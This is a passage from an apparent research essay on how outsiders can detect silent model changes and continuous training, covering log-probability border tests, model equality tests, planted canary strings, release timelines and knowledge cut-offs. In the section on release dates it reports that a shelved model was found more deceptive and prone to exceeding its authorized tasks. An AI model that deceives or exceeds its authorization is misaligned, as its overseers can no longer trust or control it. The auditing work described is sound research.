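leaving all other tokens aside. At a temperature of 1, widening the gap from 0 to 0.02 raises *p* from 50% to 50.5%, and a tester would need tens of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change raises *p* from 50% to 88%, and a gap of 0.05 raises it to 99.3%. A model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

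A low temperature makes the test worse on most prompts, because one answer scores clearly higher than the rest. The information one answer gives about the gap between the top two scores is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². At an exact tie this equals 1/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as *T* approaches zero, but with any fixed nonzero gap, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*² and the information disappears. For example, if one score leads by 1, a small change in the weights won't alter the answer at a temperature near zero.

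Border inputs were easy to find. The tester sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Although exact ties should almost never occur, answers vary because models store scores with limited precision and small fluctuations in the serving machines decide the near-ties. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. The tester then records 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks need only three answers per prompt.

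On nine open models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The best version of model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.88 overall but cost $67 a year.

In the field, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different samples and different rules for what counts as a change. One of the eight matched a public announcement that the host Together AI had, on 29 January, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The monitored endpoints were cheap, at an average of $1.20 per million output tokens against $12 for GPT-4.1, so the study is weak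 evidence about the laboratories' best models. B3IT also fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token the tester sees is then not the first one the model produced.

Because B3IT compares each day with a fixed reference, it can catch slow drift that a comparison of adjacent days would miss. But a border input works only once, because the first real change usually breaks the tie and later changes leave the answer as it is. The tester would then see only one change, even if there may have been a hundred. To detect repeated changes, a tester could find new border inputs every week and record how long each tie lasts. If the weights are frozen and the machines steady, a tie should last for months, whereas nightly checkpoints would break most ties within days. Nobody has published such a study of a frontier model, and at a few dollars per model it would be one of the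 cheapest ways to look for rolling release.

### Tests that need a reference

Other methods were built for a different suspicion, that a host sells one model and serves another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the genuine model. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E *k*(*y*, *y*′) + E *k*(*r*, *r*′) − 2E *k*(*y*, *r*).

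Here *k* measures how similar two texts are, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, and *r* and *r*′ come from the reference. If both samples have the same source, answers are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical distortion 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

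*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester runs the genuine model locally, generates, say, 100 answers to the same prompt, and ranks all 101 answers by how unlikely their words are under the genuine model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its places over many prompts should be spread evenly. Clustering near one end indicates a different model. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness by comparing the sorted places with evenly spaced ones. Because the prompts can be ordinary user questions, a dishonest provider would find this test much harder to recognise, and to answer with the genuine model, than one that sends a lone "x" every hour.

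Whether outsiders can use these tests to detect continuous training depends on where the reference comes from. The rank-based test requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Model equality testing requires only reference answers, which a tester can record from the service today and compare with next month's. The log probability study used it this way, with much less success than it had with its own method. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a third kind of reference, the developer's official endpoint. They ask for simple choices, such as a random number or a colour, and compare how often each option comes up at a reseller and at the official endpoint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It can show that a reseller is serving a different model, but if the laboratory itself is changing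 the model, the official endpoint changes too, and its answers may still match the reseller's.

### Finding the cause of a change

None of these tests can show why the answers changed. The cause may be new weights, hidden instructions, routing, a mistake, or quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Miao and colleagues found that changes to instructions or settings could make their test report a change when the model had stayed the same, and they state that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish these causes.

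Model equality testing can miss quantisation, and it can also mistake a difference in serving software for a change of model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The same study found large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable host, because serving software differs.

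In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked several hosts of Kimi K2, an open model made by Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint never changed, while nearly every check at DeepInfra registered a change. DeepInfra was hosting another company's published model, so unsteady serving is a far more likely explanation than constant retraining, though from outside the pattern looks exactly like rolling release. In December the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to a different hardware supplier.

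The best-documented case at a frontier laboratory is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August 2025 users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic found three faults, none of which involved training:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a longer context window. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.
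- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. English questions occasionally got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them.
- New code for choosing tokens, deployed at about the same time, exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

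The result of an hourly test would have depended on chance. If each request had been misrouted independently, a tester sending 24 requests a day would have had at least one misrouted on 17% of days in early August, and on 98% of days at the peak rate. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so one tester might have seen a completely changed model and another no change. They could easily have concluded that Anthropic was testing a new checkpoint on some customers. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even with full access to its own systems. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes.

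The pattern of a change gives some clues to its cause. The wrong setting affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, on Anthropic's own service but not on Amazon's or Google's. New weights for one model would not alter the other two, so a simultaneous change in several models suggests a change in the system that serves them. In the log probability study, one endpoint began to return different tokens with exactly the same probabilities as before, which suggests a change in how the provider splits text into tokens. New weights would have changed the probabilities too.

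A return to the old distribution does not show whether the weights had changed. Claude's answers recovered when Anthropic repaired its bugs, but GPT-4o's also recovered in April 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update that had changed the weights. Drift that continued for months without reversing would be harder to attribute to a bug, especially if it appeared at several hosts of the same model but not in the company's other models. A provider could still cause such drift without further training, by revising its hidden instructions every week.

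To test whether a model is being updated live within a single account, the tester can use a second account as a control. One account gives the model consistent feedback, the other gives none, and both send the same test prompts in the same minute. New instructions or hardware should affect both accounts equally, apart from staggered rollouts and routing of the kind Anthropic described. Repeating the test with several fresh pairs of accounts would average out those differences. Stored notes have to be off in both accounts.

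## Planted text as a test of whether a model learns from new data

A change in a model's answers can come from a new instruction, a different processor or a bug, but none of these would teach the model a nine-digit number that somebody made up last week. An investigator can therefore invent a piece of text, put it where a company might collect training data, such as chats or web pages, and later check whether the model has learned it. The idea predates computing, and *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes how mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps.

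### Ranking the planted string among its controls

Researchers call a planted text a canary. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the news articles they used to train a small language model. They then calculated the probability the trained model assigned to that sentence and to each alternative with a different nine-digit number. The planted sentence was the most probable of the billion, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

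They turned the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ rank,

where *N* is the number of possible strings. Exposure is 0 for the last place, 1 for the middle of the list, and about 30 for first place among a billion.

An outsider doesn't need a billion alternatives. Suppose an investigator draws 1,000 random strings, plants one and keeps the other 999 secret as controls. If the model never learned the planted string, nothing distinguishes it from the controls, and each of the 1,000 is equally likely to rank first. With *n* controls, the chance that the planted one does so is

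1/(*n* + 1) = 1/1,000.

The chance that the planted string ranks among the first *k* is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), so seventh place has a *p*-value of 0.7%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove this bound in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. The bound holds even if the model favours strings with many sevens, because the investigator was no more likely to plant such a string than to keep it as a control.

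The proof has two conditions. The investigator must draw the planted string and the controls at random from the same source before planting anything. Comparing an old article with later ones doesn't meet this condition, since later articles mention later events and a model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. The planted string must also have no influence on other text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and might equally have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model that had never been trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name would appear in the reviews and fan pages it was trained on. A random string hidden in the code of a web page avoids this problem because nobody writes about it.

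### Why one string is not enough

If a planted string ranks first by luck on a frozen model, it will rank first again next week, so repeating the test adds no evidence. A second planted string with its own controls does add evidence, because the chance that both rank first by luck is one in a million. A second string is also useful because the first may never enter the training data, or a filter may remove it.

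Many strings can also reveal learning that is too weak to show in any one of them. Let *u* be the share of controls that a planted string outranks. Without learning, *u* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the average over *m* independent strings has a standard deviation of 0.29/√*m*. If learning raises the expected value of *u* to *A*, the average will typically lie three standard deviations above chance when

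*m* = (0.87/(*A* − 0.5))².

*A* is the AUC from the tests of served models, which here means the chance that a planted string ranks above a control. If *A* is 0.6, the test needs about 75 strings.

Planting many strings together can weaken the test. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) covers how to choose canaries that interfere less with one another. Plain random strings seem fairly safe. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) put several independent watermarks into one training set. Each watermark was a secret random pattern spread over many documents. Random character strings kept their strength, but watermarks that replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets weakened one another.

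### Testing without log probabilities

The rank test needs the probability of a whole string. Even services that return log probabilities usually list only the most likely next tokens, and the tokens of a random string are unlikely to be among them.

Invented facts are easier to test. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) gives the example "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". An investigator could plant text about 20 invented dishes, drawing each one's home country at random from the same list of ten. Later, the investigator asks the service many times where each dish comes from, shuffling the ten countries each time, and records the most frequent answer for each dish. A model that hasn't learned the planted facts will match about two of the 20 countries, and has about a 0.04% chance of matching eight or more. These odds hold even if the model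 tends to guess Italy, because the investigator assigned the countries at random.

A model's answers are a less sensitive test than the probabilities it assigns to text. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares both because a model can give a planted code a slightly higher probability without producing it. Chatbots in particular tend not to reproduce training text in response to standard prompts, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains. Researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT only after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public interface. A chatbot that can't identify Heritage Pie may therefore still have been trained on text about it.

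### How often a model must see the text

In early experiments, the degree of memorisation varied widely between models. Carlini and colleagues found that a small translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, fully memorised a canary after four insertions. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion tool for email, which Google had trained on messages from millions of users. After 10,000 insertions among about a billion sequences, the canary's exposure was only 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases.

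Of the published tests, the one on Smart Compose comes closest to testing a commercial system that learns from its users. But the testers included Google staff, who added the canaries directly to the training data. No outsider appears to have published a test that plants canaries in conversations with a commercial chatbot.

Meeus and colleagues planted traps in books that were part of the 3 trillion tokens used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Traps of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times, gave an AUC of 0.748. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable. Among the long, heavily repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to 0.8 for the least predictable.

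Larger models need fewer copies. Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes, the random-looking codes that computers calculate from files. Programmers had posted these hashes on a question-and-answer site that was part of BLOOM's training data. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times, and one 128-character hash was clearly detectable after 12. Copies within a single document seemed to count for less, so an investigator should spread the copies over many conversations or pages.

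The best recent measurements come from models built for the purpose. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts at random, between 0 and 256 times each, into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the AUC for the largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, with each text scored by the model's average error on it. The numbers of strings are rough estimates from the formula above.

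| Copies of each text | AUC, invented biographies | Strings needed | AUC, passages from little-known books | Strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | about 520 | 0.54 | about 490 |
| 4 | 0.65 | about 33 | 0.56 | about 240 |
| 16 | 0.90 | about 5 | 0.73 | about 14 |
| 64 | 1.00 | a few | 1.00 | a few |

About a thousand planted copies therefore make a better test as 60 biographies with 16 copies each than as 1,000 biographies with one copy each. Other recent work also indicates that a few copies are rarely enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found no useful signal when it applied the standard test to ordinary text with little repetition, and *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim recall of text a model trained on fewer than four times poses no significant risk.

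Dilution makes a frontier model harder to test. The same 16 copies had a weaker effect in the 500-billion-token model than in one trained on 100 billion. If only their share of the data mattered, matching 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would take 480 copies in 15 trillion, the amount used for Meta's Llama 3. Fewer copies would be needed in a frontier model because it is larger, and fewer still if the developer fine-tuned it on a small set of recent chats. A developer can also train a model in a way that reduces memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) reports that two open models trained this way, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, showed no verbatim memory of planted passages after up to 128 exposures.

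A model's memorization of planted text can fade as training continues. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished *Hubble* model no longer had them memorized. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly. Carlini and colleagues found that a canary's exposure jumped just after the model trained on it, then declined until the model trained on it again. If a company trained on new chats every night, the trace of a planted text might therefore be strongest within days of planting. An investigator who planted text in January and tested in July could miss it.

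### Feedback that leaves no text behind

All these experiments trained models to predict the planted text itself. A company that trains on live use by reinforcement learning may never train its model to predict what users write. Cursor's formula for Tab, for instance, adjusts only the probability of the model's suggestions, not that of the user's code. If a user writes "Heritage Pie is from Argentina" and gives the reply a thumbs-up, training makes similar replies more likely, but the model may learn nothing about the pie.

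Training on example replies has a similar gap, because developers can mask the user's message so that the model reads it but isn't trained to predict it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses canaries to show that this masking controls what a model memorises. Asking the assistant to repeat the string would put it in the reply, but probably wouldn't help much. A model that copies a string from the conversation already gives each token a probability close to 1, so training on it changes little.

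The evidence mostly supports this reasoning. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), cites a study that found minimal evidence of models memorising data from reinforcement learning. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that an open model trained by reinforcement learning on published questions reproduced some of them word for word, a result the paper calls counterintuitive. So a model can occasionally memorise planted text during reinforcement learning, but an investigator can't count on it.

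*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to test whether a provider secretly uses customers' documents in reinforcement learning, by planting a habit instead of a text. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives better feedback when the model's answer contains an unusual feature, such as a particular sequence of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents together with the feedback, the model should become more likely to produce that feature whenever it sees the marker.

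The three Google researchers simulated this with 100 small models, half trained with the documents and half without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, the test caught 67% of those trained with them, though the uncertainty range ran from 33% to 77%. A conventional text canary did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54. Even in the successful test, the marker made the flourish only about 8% more probable, because most of the preference got lost between the feedback and the finished model.

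Without log probabilities, the test therefore requires a very large number of answers. Suppose the flourish normally appears in 1% of answers and the marker raises this to 1.08%. A tester would need nearly 280,000 answers with the marker, and as many without it, for the difference to reach three standard deviations.

The planted examples also made up 1% of the training data, and the signal vanished below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues consider 1% attainable because published reinforcement learning datasets contain only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. An outsider could not reach 1% of a training round for Tab, because that would take at least 250,000 requests in two hours or less.

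An investigator who only wants to test whether a model learns from feedback could drop the documents and reward an arbitrary choice. For example, several accounts could ask for ship names and approve only those that begin with a letter drawn at random beforehand. The rank test still applies, but with 26 letters, the drawn letter has a 1 in 26 chance of ranking first by luck. With three independent habits of this kind, the chance that all three would rank first by luck is 1 in 17,576. It is unknown whether a large service would pick up such a habit.

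### False alarms and lost strings

Search or stored memory can cause a false alarm by supplying the invented fact without any training. The tester has to either turn search off or plant the text only in chats, and then ask the final questions from a new account with memory turned off.

An investigator can also contaminate the test by submitting the planted answer and all its controls through an account that allows training, because the company could then train on the controls too. Testing from an account that forbids training reduces this risk, as does drawing new random strings as controls for each round.

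More often the planted text never reaches the model. Companies remove duplicates, and hundreds of identical messages are easy to find. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes slightly altered copies instead. Rewriting a fact completely may work even better. Among the larger *Hubble* models, the one trained on paraphrased biographies answered questions from a name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies, when the biographies were repeated many times. Privacy filters may also remove random strings, which look like passwords or account numbers. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to write unique canaries that resemble ordinary emails.

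The account must also permit training. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer an opt-out. As a control, the investigator can plant a second set of facts from accounts that have opted out. If the model learns both sets equally well, the text has probably leaked by some other route.

### Following the strings from week to week

To look for continuous training, the investigator should invent all the strings after the model's announced release. A frozen model can't have learned strings that didn't exist when it was released, whatever its stated knowledge cut-off. The investigator then plants a new batch every week and tests all the batches, old and new, under the same model name.

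If the company replaces the model once without saying so, several batches may become detectable on the same day, while batches planted later stay at chance. Under rolling release, the batches would become detectable one after another, each some days or weeks after it was planted. Under live updating, a string could appear in the model's output within minutes of the conversation, perhaps only for the account that supplied it.

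Planted strings may not appear in a model's output in the order the model learned them. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that training on unrelated facts made models reveal more of what they had memorised earlier, while their recall of decoys didn't rise. A batch that surfaces in June may therefore have entered the weights in March. This would make it harder to date the training, but it couldn't make a frozen model recall a string invented after its release.

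If successive batches of planted text became detectable over several weeks, with search and memory off and detection of the opted-out strings still at chance, rolling release or live updating would be by far the most likely explanation. A hardware fault couldn't give the model the investigator's random choices. A company could in principle write them into the model's hidden instructions, but it would have no reason to.

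A negative result is only weak evidence that a company isn't training continuously. The company may have filtered out the strings, trained on too few copies for the model to learn them, or saved the chats for next year's model. Its continuous training may also take place in simulation, or on a model that only its staff can use. Even Composer, which is trained live, might give a negative result because it never learned where Heritage Pie comes from.

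## Release dates, version names and knowledge cut-offs

Anyone can look up a company's release dates, whereas planting text and waiting for it to surface in a model's answers can take months. OpenAI now releases a new main model about every eight weeks, often with a version number that differs from the last by only 0.1. These releases could be periodic copies of a single model that never stops training.

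### The intervals between releases

The dates below come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list that volunteers maintain.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
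| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The gaps between releases average 57 days and are not getting shorter. The first six release dates are all Thursdays, which is why the first five gaps are whole numbers of weeks. There is no reason for training to finish on Thursdays, so the dates reflect how OpenAI plans its launches.

The gaps also depend on what counts as a release. The news digest AI News Today lists GPT-5.3-Codex under 24 February, when it reached OpenAI's API, and using that date changes the gaps of 56 and 28 days to 75 and 9. For GPT-6 Astra, 3 September was only the start of a phased release that went first to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

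The table leaves out OpenAI's cheaper models. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, came out a week apart, on 22 and 29 September. A continuous training run could produce a new checkpoint in a week, but two separate projects could also finish a week apart. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol during its September training pause, so it had probably finished training the model before the pause began. But the pause covered only the most capable models, so it may not have applied to Sol.

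Anthropic's releases are just as frequent. Its Opus line went from 4.5 through 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 to 5.5, and its more expensive Fable line had reached version 5.2 by November 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four current models, with input prices starting at $0.10 per million tokens for the cheapest and $10 for the most expensive. These models probably differ in size. A training run adjusts one set of weights, so models of different sizes need at least some separate training. Anthropic therefore probably has several training projects under way, whether or not any of them is continuous.

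Competition gives laboratories a reason to release often. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost it, and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, two points more than Carbon and five more than GPT-6 Astra, and its price per token was 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A laboratory under this pressure will release an improvement as soon as it has one, however it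 trained the model.

### Three processes with the same timetable

Developers usually train a base model on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses reinforcement learning and other methods. Let *b* be the weights of a base model, *d* the tasks and data for one release, and *T* the training that turns the starting weights into the released weights θ. Each of the following processes can produce a release every eight weeks.

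| Process | Weights of release *n* | One way to release every eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | θₙ = *T*(*b*ₙ, *d*ₙ) | Four teams start eight weeks apart, and each takes 32 weeks |
| Repeated post-training | θₙ = *T*(*b*, *d*ₙ) | Each round has four weeks of training and four of testing |
| One unbroken run | θₙ = *T*(θₙ₋₁, *d*ₙ) | The company freezes a copy every eight weeks |

The release dates should change an observer's opinion only as far as one process predicts them better than another:

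odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(dates | unbroken run) / *P*(dates | other processes).

All three processes can produce these dates, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely move.

If a laboratory trains one model continuously, each release starts with everything its predecessor learned, including any planted text. If the laboratory returns to the base model for each release, text that the previous model learned in post-training is lost unless the laboratory trains on it again. A tester who had taught a model 50 invented facts could check whether its successor lost nearly all of them at once, which would suggest a fresh start, or whether a few disappeared with each release, which would look more like forgetting during continued training.

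A failed release can also help distinguish an unbroken training run from repeated post-training of the same base. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. In an unbroken run, the next release would inherit those habits unless OpenAI trained them away or returned to an earlier checkpoint. With repeated post-training, OpenAI could discard the whole round and start again from the base with different scoring.

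24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report relaying The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models. That plan best fits repeated post-training. But the wording is second-hand and translated, and "base" might mean the shelved model itself, so that its successors would continue from its weights. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI had planned larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra before it released the first one.

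The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that OpenAI built it on an existing base model. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems. The launch came 47 days after the September pause ended. That period, which included testing, is very short for building a frontier base model from scratch, but it could be enough for a round of post-training. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained the model to make documents that follow professional conventions more closely, which is typical post-training work. OpenAI could also have taken the weights from a run that had been going since the summer.

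If OpenAI had released the model it built and then shelved, the gap after GPT-6 Astra would have been between 28 and 58 days instead of 75. Someone who had only the release dates would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

### What the laboratories say about cut-offs

A knowledge cut-off roughly indicates when the company last added a substantial amount of new text. If every release has a later cut-off than the one before, the company may be training continuously on new text. If several releases share a cut-off, they probably differ only in post-training.

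The date below for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*. AI News Today reports the official date for GPT-5.2. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* puts GPT-5.5 near December 2025, about four months ahead of GPT-5.4. The dates for Anthropic's models come from *Models overview* and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, except for the Opus 5 date, which comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

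| Laboratory | Models | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | August 2025 |
| | GPT-5.4 | about August 2025 |
| | GPT-5.5 | about December 2025 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 |
| | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | August 2025 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or January 2026 |
| | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | January 2026 |
| | Opus 5 | May 2026 |
| | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |

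The cut-offs stay the same for a few releases and then jump by up to five months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 twelve weeks after GPT-5.2 with apparently no newer knowledge, and Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 the same date as Fable 5.1. This looks like several rounds of post-training on one body of text, followed by a larger refresh. It fits poorly with a training run that constantly takes in new text and provides an updated copy of the model for each release.

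The delay between cut-off and release is also long, at 126 days for GPT-6 Astra and about six months for GPT-5.4. With rolling releases trained on fresh text, the delay would probably be days or weeks.

None of this rules out continuous reinforcement learning, because that teaches a model few facts about the world. A cut-off that advances with every release wouldn't prove continuous training either, because a laboratory can add recent text near the end of each separate project, as Google did with company material in the model for its own programmers.

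Anthropic's help page opens with the words "While we're constantly updating Claude's data, each model has a knowledge cutoff". Constantly updating the data need not mean continuously training a model, because a company can collect data every day and train on it twice a year, and the same sentence confirms that each model has a cutoff.

### How outsiders measure a cut-off

A tester can check a stated cut-off with a quiz. For each month, the tester writes perhaps 100 questions about that month's events, each with four possible answers, and puts them to the model with search turned off. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

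0.25 + 0.75*k*.

The measured cut-off is the month in which the score drops to about 25%. If a model's weights are public, the tester can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to each monthly version of the same encyclopaedia article. The version with the highest probability indicates the age of the text the model learned from.

The quiz score usually falls gradually, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose that *a* months after an event, the share of its eventual coverage that already exists is

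1 − exp(−*a*/6).

On this invented curve, 15% of the eventual coverage exists after one month and 63% after six. If a model needs half of that coverage to answer reliably, its reliable knowledge ends about four months before the developer stopped collecting text. Old copies of web pages in the training data can make the measured cut-off even earlier.

Anthropic publishes both dates for some models. It says that it trained Sonnet 4.5 on information through July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. For Sonnet 4.6, an earlier version of *Models overview* gives August 2025 as the reliable date and January 2026 as the end of the training data. The help page says that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 on data "up until August 2025", so it apparently uses the reliable date for this model, although it uses the training date, July 2025, for Haiku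 4.5. Anyone comparing Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 on the help page alone would see an advance of one month, although the training data had advanced by six.

A measured cut-off date can also be later than the stated one, because examples written for post-training may mention recent events or the hidden instructions may contain news.

Weekly four-option quizzes on recent events could help detect continuous training under a single model name. A frozen model should keep scoring 25%, by guessing, on events after its release, however long the tester waits. If a model's score on July's events rose from 25% in August to 60% in October, with search off, the company would almost certainly have changed the weights or supplied the news in some other way. Unlike planted text, the quiz needs no special accounts and covers whatever the company collects from the web. But the tester can't draw the answers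 at random, so the questions should concern details nobody could have predicted, such as exact vote counts.

### Names that move and names that stay

OpenAI gives most of its updates new names, but DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, long released updates under a single name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months, which is similar to OpenAI's pace. DeepSeek disclosed the changes in its release notes, but a program that called deepseek-chat got a different model after each release without any change to its code.

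Other laboratories say openly that the model behind an alias changes over time. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's cloud documentation, which says an auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's statement that its aliases "update over time". Only two of the nine providers they examined publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to.

A date in the name used to help customers recognise a snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed versions, and OpenAI lists the undated gpt-6-astra as a snapshot. Customers now have to read the documentation to know whether the model behind a name can change.

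OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped giving a new name to each version of the models closest to those in ChatGPT. It offered developers GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5.1 Chat, GPT-5.2 Chat and GPT-5.3 Chat, then introduced chat-latest. Endoflife.date dates chat-latest to 5 May 2026, but its first release in OpenAI's changelog is from 28 May. On 8 May, OpenAI announced the retirement of the last two named versions, and it shut them down on 10 August. Customers now depend on the changelog to learn about changes to these models.

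Laboratories promise to keep snapshots fixed, but not to keep them available. In older documentation, OpenAI promised to keep pinned versions for at least three months after an update, except for chatgpt-4o-latest. According to endoflife.date, OpenAI now usually gives six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months' for specialised variants. A tester who wants to compare an old snapshot with its successor has to record the old one's answers before it is shut down. Sometimes another host keeps a model available for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September.

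Outsiders mostly have to trust these promises, although log probability tracking can test some of them. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so it is hard to alter a version by accident, but customers still have to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the hash.

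### Unnamed test models

Laboratories also let the public try models without saying who made them. In spring 2024, a model called im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot appeared on a leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and OpenAI staff later confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4o. Mynavi News reports that the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra already led AA-3D, a ranking based on people's votes between 3D designs, when OpenAI announced the model. Unless the votes came in within hours, people were judging its work before they could buy it.

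An unnamed model on a leaderboard proves that a candidate exists before its release date, which is true of all three processes. A series of unnamed models would be more informative. If five from one laboratory appeared at weekly intervals, each gave answers only slightly different from the last, and all five shared the same odd errors, they might be successive checkpoints of one run. But a laboratory that trained five variants of one base model in parallel and tested them one after another could produce almost the same pattern. Leaderboard operators also decide which models answer which questions, so a tester may not get enough answers from any one candidate to tell the difference.

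### A model without release dates

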